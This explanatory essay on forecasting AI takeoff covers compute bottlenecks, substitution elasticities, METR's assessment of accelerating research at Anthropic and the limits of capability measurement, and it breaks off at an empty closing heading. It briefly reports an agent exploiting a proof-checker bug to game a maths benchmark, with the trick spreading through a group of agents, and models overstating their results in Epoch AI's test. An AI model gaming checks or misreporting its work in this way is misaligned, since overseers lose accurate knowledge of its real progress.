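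Amdahl's law is the simplest way to estimate how much this matters. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. If a share *f* of a job goes *S* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

times faster. Even if *S* is infinite, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the law to science. Making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by about 65%, and making it infinitely fast would add only about one more percentage point.

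Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions the standard counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which applies when people use a faster machine to tackle a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A company with many researchers and few chips could also change how it works, by designing experiments more carefully, stopping hopeless ones early and testing ideas on smaller models.

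Economists measure how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Their usual formula, applied to AI research with equal weights on compute and labour, is

speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit. With *K* still at 1, the speed approaches 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

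| Elasticity σ | Fastest possible progress with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's speed |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so a small error in measuring σ greatly changes the forecast.

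According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and values in that range would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Epoch AI argued that an elasticity as low as 0.7, one estimate for US manufacturing, would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

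Forethought doubts that the figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists typically estimated them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. The factory data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of employing cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

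Forethought's last argument is that the ceilings are too low. It finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress even tenfold, so it favours an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Its own estimate is fairly modest, with a 10 to 40% chance that software progress without more hardware would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

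### Two estimates from the AI companies

Data from AI companies would be better evidence than data from factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how they responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and labour substitute easily for each other, a company should shift heavily towards whichever is getting cheaper.

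Their main model gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments of 2.58, well above 1, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. Their second model gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two models use the same 27 observations but differ in which input is treated as scarce. In the main model, that input is raw computing power, which became much cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that they were using it in place of people. In the alternative model, the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Their cost rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing. Companies still spent a growing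 share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not know which model is right, and they cannot settle the question with their data. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they can estimate any trade-off between experiments and people only from changes in headcount. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

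The ratio itself is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The two ratios may rest on different definitions of research, but one is 27 times the other. The error would not matter if the ratio were off by the same factor everywhere, but there is little reason to assume so.

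Past progress is evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not. Davidson adds that the pace of progress at Anthropic has recently about doubled without faster growth in training compute, and takes this as evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against a ceiling at several times today's speed.

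Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as growth without bound, which an elasticity of 0.91 would almost certainly prevent. But an elasticity below 1 could still allow progress at several hundred times today's speed, and people living through that would probably not care whether growth had a limit.

### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Some of the algorithmic progress of the past decade may have come from the growth in computing power, which would weaken the argument from history.

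An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage over older ones grows with the computing power used for training. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes 2025 experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with its predecessor. It cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 6 in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 28 at 10¹⁷. The researchers estimated a factor of about 91 for runs the size of those that introduced the Transformer in 2017. Someone who compared the two designs using more and more computing power would have seen steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented anything new.

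Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155 times more efficient for a run fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 13 months at a fixed scale, compared with every 7 months as runs grew. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so without another invention of that size, efficiency at a fixed scale would improve far more slowly.

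An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would have to rely on the slower kind of progress. Going from 7 months to 13 multiplies the rate, and therefore the estimate of *r*, by about 0.54. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a very similar adjustment, a factor of 9/16. Estimates of *r* without such an adjustment are probably too high.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, more research doesn't improve the AI until somebody builds more hardware.

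They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because their machines kept getting larger. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought adds that each new scale may bring its own set of undiscovered algorithms. An explosion that began on much larger machines than today's could then go further than past progress suggests. Nobody has cleanly measured how scale affects the reinforcement learning that companies now do after a model's main training, although Forethought suspects that it also works better at scale.

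### Time that more researchers cannot save

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, AI research could go through only about four rounds of improvement a year, however many researchers worked on each. By contrast, the tenth doubling of software took four days in the earlier worked example with an *r* of 2.

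Companies can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to train an equally good model in less time. But a company that shortens its runs gives up the more capable model it could have trained in the full three months. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the problem extends well beyond training runs. The growth law puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and he calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because the engineers have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

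There is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

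Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

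### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this idea rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported.

Diminishing returns are a strong reason to question those assumptions. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that although training that many people took decades, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work. At the recent combined growth rate of hardware and efficiency, it could run that many at no extra cost after about 15 months.

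The reply works for a single increase, but an explosion needs the number of researchers to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the problems. The 15 months also include new chips, which a software-only loop would not have. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, the reply covers only the thinking part of research.

Chan and colleagues estimate *r* for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. From the average, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it.

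That calculation uses a value of 1.40 for λ, the exponent for how well research runs in parallel. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is instead 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden use, and *r* stays the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about six years. Software would have to become nearly a trillion times better in that time, which may be more than is physically possible. So an *r* comfortably above 1 only partly answers Thorstad's doubt, since progress could accelerate and still take years to become dramatically faster.

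Current AI systems seem to run out of ideas quickly. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, Cunningham and colleagues report. Returns to spending on human contributors fell much more slowly. Better agents may keep making progress for longer, but the experiment does not show how much longer.

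### DeepMind's four pathways and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the loop is only one of them. They define superintelligence as AI that is more capable than large organisations of people, which is a stricter standard than outperforming the best individuals.

One pathway to superintelligence is to keep scaling up, by building larger models and running more and faster copies of them. Another is a new approach to building AI, which may be nearly impossible to forecast. Large groups of human-level AIs might also become superintelligent together, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single member could. The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, defined broadly here to include AI that produces better training data for its successors and groups of AIs that become more productive as their members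 specialise.

Several of these pathways could operate at once, so blocking one need not block the rest. For example, if individual AIs never got much beyond human level, a company could still run millions of them. Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions.

| Friction | What might overcome it | How serious they think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate themselves | Probably a drag on progress and not a complete block, if computing power can produce data |
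| Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing | Revenue from AI, and more efficient AI | Minor if progress comes from better algorithms, possibly major if it comes only from scaling |
| Today's kind of neural network is not enough | New research, which weaker AI can help with | Unclear |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers | Perhaps minor |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from raw data and from acting in the world | Unclear, but could tie progress to the speed of physical experiments |
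| Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests written by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific discovery | Unsolved, and could soon slow progress |
| Governments or companies slow down on purpose | Economic and military competition | Plausible |

They formally leave open how important each of the seven is. They come closest to dismissing the worry that research gets harder, because they doubt that millions of artificial researchers would make little difference.

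The difficulty of measuring improvement probably deserves more attention than it gets. A self-improving system needs to test whether a change made it better, and if the test is faulty, the system can get very good at the test without getting better at anything else. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, and anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have seen what appeared to be rapid progress. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

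### From the best AI researcher to superintelligence

So far, the question has been how fast AI can get better at improving AI. A superintelligence also has to be good at nearly everything else, including law, medicine, management and diplomacy.

Karthik Tadepalli considers the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI the main point of disagreement about superintelligence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project's model treats this step as just another milestone of AI research. If the model is right, anything that speeds up AI research also brings general superintelligence closer. People who expect a longer wait usually reply that the step depends on things outside AI companies, such as data on other kinds of work.

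There is a good case for treating AI's weakness in fields such as law as one more research problem. If AI is bad at law because it learns too slowly from examples, a superhuman AI researcher can work on making it learn faster. People become excellent lawyers after some years of study and practice, so a good enough learner does not need an enormous amount of data. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. That could quickly turn narrow progress into general progress.

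The opposing argument starts from the quick feedback in AI research. An agent can change an algorithm, run it and soon see whether it works. Lawyers and diplomats may wait years to find out whether their advice was good, and even then the outcome may have had other causes. Chan and colleagues name biology as a field where feedback from the real world is slower, noisier or more expensive. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if its training data were just as plentiful but contained only the science known before Newton.

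Cunningham and colleagues combine the two views in one model, which separates the narrow ability that improves algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability feeds back into the loop, which accelerates if its total strength is above 1. Broad abilities also accelerate only if the total stays above 1 after adding a term for how their response to better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, but each 1% gain in algorithms makes broad abilities 0.3% less responsive to the next gain. The sum is 0.9, so AI research accelerates while progress in broad abilities slows down.

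They think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be confined to narrow abilities. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow. A superhuman AI researcher might then exist for years before any system meets the usual definition of superintelligence.

Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, largely because of data on faster AI research at Anthropic. Tadepalli doubts that AI labour caused most of that speed-up. Even if it did, he argues, the data concern only AI research, so they give no new information about the ceiling to someone who already expected progress to stop short of superintelligence. The project's 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 therefore depends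 on an assumption that the new data did not test.

The need for outside data is probably a smaller obstacle to matching top experts than to far surpassing them. Human experts leave records of their work, and they can judge whether an AI's work is as good. Nobody has examples of diplomacy or management far above the human level, so recognising it may require waiting for the results. A company could have a thousand copies of an AI manage a thousand projects at once, but if each project takes a year, the AI has to wait a year before it can try out what it learned.

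### Why the limits are hard to test in advance

Most of these limits have little effect until the loop is well under way. In the elasticity formula, ten times as much research labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1, a difference nobody could detect in practice. With a thousand times as much labour, the figures are 10 and 32, and with 100,000 times, they are 20 and 316. A company would therefore have to be far into automated research before it could tell whether it was approaching a ceiling.

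Early acceleration could also look like the start of an explosion and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts" because it will help with some parts of building a model much more than others. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper would make training as a whole 1.8 times more efficient, but making it a further hundred times cheaper would raise that figure only to about 2.

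Trammell suggests a test that is possible now, which is to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and see when additional agents stop helping. This would measure the limit for present-day agents, which may be very different from those that eventually take over AI research. Scale-dependent algorithms are harder to test for, because leading companies have never stopped adding computing power for long enough to show what happens when it stays constant. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* describes what is probably its most important unknown as something that nobody can measure yet and that has no historical analogue.

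Knowing *r* exactly would therefore not be enough to forecast the speed of takeoff. If a shortage of chips limits progress to four times its present speed, a year of automated research brings at most four years' worth of software progress, even with an *r* of 2. If the limit is instead a thousand times the present speed, the same *r* could take AI close to the limits of software within that year.

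## What can be measured now, and what the measurements miss

Forecasting takeoff also requires knowing how fast AI is improving today and how much of that improvement comes from AI's own work. Errors in these estimates matter more than they would in most forecasts, because in an accelerating process the current pace affects the pace at every later stage. The best public evidence is about one company, Anthropic, and outsiders can check only part of it.

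### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small team from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. The team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR's team amounted to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In eleven weeks, they interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied Anthropic's internal data on headcount, use of AI, training compute and benchmark results. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

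METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most but not all of the team held this view (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated how much faster AECI scores have risen since October 2025 than before.

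| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses evidence it could not publish | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. This estimate is less certain than its 95% interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the difficulty assumption alone can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

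An assumption about difficulty can matter this much because intelligence has no natural unit. Suppose the longest task an AI can do goes from one hour to two, then four, then sixteen, in successive years. The last year brought twice as much progress as the year before if we count doublings, but six times as much if we count hours. Both counts are correct, and more data on the same tasks would not settle which to use.

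METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also warned about the baseline, because Anthropic had improved fairly slowly before late 2025, and about the newer models, which might be overfitted to the benchmarks. Either problem would push the estimate up.

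The unreleased models are the best reason to think that the change is real and lasting. The results from released models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

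### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

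The AECI figures are only the part of the case that METR was free to publish. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

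That trust calls for some caution. One member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

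### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's employees disagree among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

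METR is more confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also thinks that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Any contributions AI made came mostly from helping people.

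Progress has also sped up before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. The cause was apparently that companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. So even if the pace doubles, that does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

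Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI did cause the doubling of progress, it must be making researchers about ten times as productive.

If better software normally accounts for half of AI progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for AI progress to become twice as fast, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If software normally accounts for two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

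Software progress depends on research labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute stays on trend, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra puts it at about 10 after several months of this, though she calls the estimate very uncertain. With an uplift of 10, it is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more than they would gain by each becoming a team of ten, because a team wastes a lot of effort on coordination.

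The calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. It shows what else would have to be true if the assumption were correct.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and superintelligence arrives within a year.

In a very simple model of accelerating AI progress, the timeline depends heavily on the starting speed. Suppose AI progress has run at *v* times its old pace for the past year, and each further stretch of the same amount of progress runs *v* times as fast as the one before. The next stretch takes 1/*v* years, the one after it takes 1/*v*² years, and the whole infinite series takes 1/(*v* − 1) years.

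| Pace over the past year, *v* | Time until the series ends |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.4 | 2 years 6 months |
| 1.9 | 1 year 1 month |
| 3 | 6 months |

Every pace in the table is within a range that METR considered possible. Like the other hyperbolas, the formula goes to infinity at its end date, so that date is not a forecast. But a forecaster who used this approach could get six months or ten years from the same report.

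The table also assumes that AI caused the entire speed-up. If the pace rose because the company hired more people, better AI would not make it rise again.

### Twelve times or 1.3 times

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. Anthropic's staff answered informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat, by clicking emoji. In October, on average, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people put little thought into their answers.

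In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines an uplift of 4 as the point at which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached even that level.

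In his explanation of METR's findings, Tadepalli had used an uplift of 7, which was enough to account for most of the acceleration. He later realised that, in Greenblatt's model, a company with that uplift would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI. He suspects that few researchers at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

OpenAI asked its own researchers about trades like these. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Greenblatt's model takes software progress to be proportional to

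(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Losing 30% of the compute multiplies progress by 0.7^0.45, or about 0.85. To make up for that, researchers have to work about 1.3 times as fast, since 1.3^0.55 is roughly 1/0.85. The answer about headcount also gives an uplift of about 1.3. According to Tadepalli, an uplift of that size would make overall AI progress only 10 to 12% faster.

The gap between 12 and 1.3 is partly an artefact. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. The two figures also come from different companies, and one is a mean while the other is a median. Tadepalli expects Anthropic's true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. Still, asking about the trade is better than asking for a multiple, because it makes people think about what the help is worth. Someone asked for a multiple may remember one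 afternoon when AI did a week's work.

METR (2026) drew a similar distinction in a survey published in May, which asked about speed and value separately. The two can differ because people with AI take on tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. If an analyst produces twenty charts in the time one used to take, but only two are worth having, speed has risen twentyfold while value has perhaps doubled. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

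Counting output can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa used the same figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

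Randomised trials can estimate how much AI helps developers by allowing it on a random selection of tasks and forbidding it on the rest. But as AI gets better, fewer developers will agree to work without it, and those who take part hold back the tasks where they most want its help. METR (2026) ran into both problems and concluded in February that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It expects the bias to grow as AI improves, so the trials will become less reliable at a time when their results matter more.

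### More chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli considers this a major gap. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026) also thinks Anthropic had good reason to shift chips towards research, because each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable when researchers can test more ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once this shift is taken into account. In the formula above, if labour and experiment compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the result. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share.

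In the simple series, the end date depends considerably on how much of the increase in pace AI caused. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one. Assuming only AI's part of that excess compounds, the series ends after 17 months if AI caused 80% of it and after two and a half years if AI caused 44%.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what Anthropic ought to have done rather than from a record of what it did. A company that already needs all its chips for training and for paying customers might give its researchers far fewer for experiments than the formula implies. In that case, AI would deserve more of the credit than Tadepalli assigns to it.

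The chips may not be a fully separate explanation if the company moved them because AI had made its researchers more productive. In that case, AI would deserve some credit for the effects of both the extra chips and the higher productivity over the past year. The distinction still matters for predicting takeoff, because a company can move only so many chips from customers to researchers before it runs out.

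### What the evidence implies for the loop

Davidson went back to the three steps of the loop after METR's assessment and asked what it implied for each.

Davidson now thinks better software adds much more research labour than he had believed. On the index, AI advanced by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he would have expected that to add far less labour. This is his largest revision, and it depends on the high estimates of labour uplift. If the true uplift were close to 1.3, the revision would be small.

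He has changed his view only slightly on the step from labour to research effort. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would take effect in the coming twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The step from effort to better software looks a bit stronger than before, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier. Davidson argues that if the pace doubled and AI did not cause it, the same effort must be producing more progress than it used to, which would also strengthen the loop once AI takes over. Sceptics about AI's contribution can avoid this conclusion only by finding another input that grew faster, such as hiring or experiment compute. Tadepalli tries to do this with an argument about chips.

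Davidson finds the evidence for accelerating progress less overwhelming than the AI Futures Project seems to.

### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic could be unusual. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and more investment in the organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

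Tadepalli notes that DeepMind has nevertheless caught up with its competitors on public benchmarks over the past six months. He takes this as evidence that AI assistance does not yet decide who leads. But in a later interview, published on 29 November, DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

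The two statements may be compatible, because AI could be doing a lot of useful work that only just offsets the growing difficulty of research. The index would then keep rising at its usual rate. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements. The October report is better evidence because it includes numbers, but a steady rise in the index does not show what would have happened without AI.

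During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code, going back to 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

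Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks because models do not reach a perfect score. But loss and AECI are different scales, and the ratio between two rates depends on the scale, so the figure of seven doesn't mean that OpenAI is speeding up more than Anthropic. No one can tell from the losses alone whether AI, human ideas or more computing power reduced them.

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI can do the creative part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

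This fits METR's finding that AI mainly helps people and does not yet replace them. But the test covers a single problem, so the difference between 15% and 2% shows little. The test is also hard to repeat, because each new generation of models needs a new discovery that is not yet in its training data. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was already in their training data, so Epoch could no longer tell how much of it they would have found on their own.

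### Why better AI is harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with about a 50% success rate. METR measures length by timing skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

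The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. METR can't find the model's limits using tasks it always completes, so the estimate depends on a few very long ones. If a model completes six out of ten such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. For many of the long tasks, METR also estimated how long a person would take rather than timing people.

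On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. The researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

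Timing three experts on each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's working time. By the time a team had finished, there would be new models to test. Estimating the times takes much less work, but then the difficulty of the test is partly a guess.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people must judge the results. In one METR task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

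AI companies have made most of their recent gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Both this training and benchmarks work best when a computer can check the answer, so AI improves fastest on the things that are easiest to measure. The ability to choose a new direction for research is hard to train and hard to test, and a company cannot hand over its research to AI that lacks it. An index like AECI could rise quickly for years while this ability barely changes, or fail to reflect a large improvement in it.

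Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", and it became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

### How late outsiders find out

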